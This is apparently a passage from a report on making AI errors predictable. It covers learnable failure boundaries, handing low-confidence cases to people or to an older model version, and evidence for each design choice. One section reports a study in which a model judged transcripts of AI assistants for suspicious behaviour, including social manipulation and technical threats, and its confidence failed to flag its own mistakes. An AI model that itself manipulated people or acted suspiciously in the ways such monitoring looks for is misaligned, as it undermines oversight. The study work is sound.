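| Loss from a wrong output, if a right one gains 4 | Accuracy the complex system needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 92.5% |
| 16 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

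Predictability therefore matters most when errors do serious harm. For film recommendations, where errors do little harm, the more accurate system will usually be better.

The calculation favours the simple system by assuming that users already know its boundary. The worker in the small-circles game accepted at least five wrong recommendations before learning the rule, which cost 80 cents. The simple system earns 0.4 cents more per case than a 95% accurate system whose errors seem random, so that worker would need 200 cases to make up the loss. Someone who uses a system only a few times would do better with the more accurate one.

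The user also needs a good alternative to the system, because foreseeing a failure helps little if working without the system is nearly as bad as accepting a wrong output. A failure boundary that looks simple to a developer may still be impossible for users to guess, like the rule about an odd number of marines.

Developers can often make a system's failures easier to predict without giving up much accuracy. Bansal and colleagues recommend considering how easily people can learn a model's error boundary when choosing between models. If two models are about equally accurate, choosing the one with simpler failures sacrifices almost no accuracy. Their experiments with the game described earlier support this, though its objects had only a few clear-cut features.

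### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A system could also withhold its answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. The user would then not need to know the error boundary, as long as confidence was reliably low in the cases where the system would fail.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better than an AI on such cases. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini questions that tested knowledge, fact-finding and reading long documents, and asked it to judge whether AI assistants in conversation transcripts were behaving suspiciously. It answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers selected the questions on which it was least confident and used 122 of them for the final test. More than 400 people answered the full set of questions without help from the researchers' AI, and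 a smaller group answered the low-confidence questions while seeing that AI's two most likely answers.

| Who answers the 122 questions | Share right |
|---|---|
| The AI | 37.7% (46 questions) |
| One unaided person, on average | 28.4% |
| Unaided people, by majority vote | 35.2% (43 questions) |
| One person who sees the AI's two likeliest answers, on average | 38.3% |
| The AI or the majority, with a perfect choice between them | 53.3% (65 questions) |

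The AI did have low confidence on harder questions. It got 46 of these 122 questions right (37.7%), compared with 68.9% of the full test set. But the questions were hard for people too, and passing all 122 to one unaided person would have reduced the number of right answers to about 35.

The majority of people were right on 19 of the questions the AI got wrong, but the system would have to identify those 19 and pass them to people to benefit from this. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped mainly when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people's accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

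On the full test set of 952 questions, the best way of dividing the work raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. The participants were not experts, and specialists might do much better on the hard science questions.

This approach depends on the confidence estimate, as the transcript tasks show most clearly. People and the AI tended to notice different warning signs. In one set of transcripts, people caught attempts at social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats, so dividing the work well could have helped. But across the transcript tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right judgments from its wrong ones, so the system had no basis for choosing which transcripts to pass to people.

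Handing cases to a person can be pointless if the system's confidence estimate is weak, even if the person is always right. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Under the game's payoffs, a user who accepts everything earns $20. If the system passes its 100 least confident cases to the user and these include 60 of the errors, the user earns $28. If they include only 20, the user does 100 cases by hand and still earns $20.

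In that last case, 80 errors remain among the 900 answers that the system didn't hand over. Users who believe that the system hands over every case it can't handle may check those answers less carefully than before. An update can also change which cases get low confidence, so the hand-overs may become unpredictable. Developers could avoid this by tying some hand-overs to fixed conditions that people can see, such as heavy rain, but they would need to know those conditions in advance.

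Sheng and Lu suggest passing risky cases to the old version of the model instead of to a person. This would keep some of the answers that users had come to rely on, but it depends on identifying the risky cases. The new version's confidence was the best guide to these on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to an answer more often improved the prediction. No single measure worked best for every task or update.

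### Which design choices have support?

The table rates the evidence that each choice would help the people who use a system.

| Design choice | Strength of support |
|---|---|
| Count new errors before releasing an update | Strong. Overall accuracy hides them, and they appeared in both simple classifiers and language models. |
| Penalise new errors in training | Moderate. It improved compatibility on three prediction tasks, but Bansal and colleagues did not test the resulting models with users. |
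| Choose simpler failures when accuracy is about equal | Moderate. Players of the assembly-line game did better, but its objects were artificial. |
| Give up accuracy for simpler failures | Weak. It makes sense when errors are costly and users can learn the boundary, but the case rests mainly on calculation. |
| Show users where a new version differs most | Weak to moderate. It worked in one experiment with a simple agent. |
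| Pass low-confidence cases to a person | Mixed. It needs a person who does better on those cases, and Xu and colleagues found no clear overall gain with non-experts. |
| Pass risky cases to the old version | Weak. Sheng and Lu describe it as a proof of concept. |
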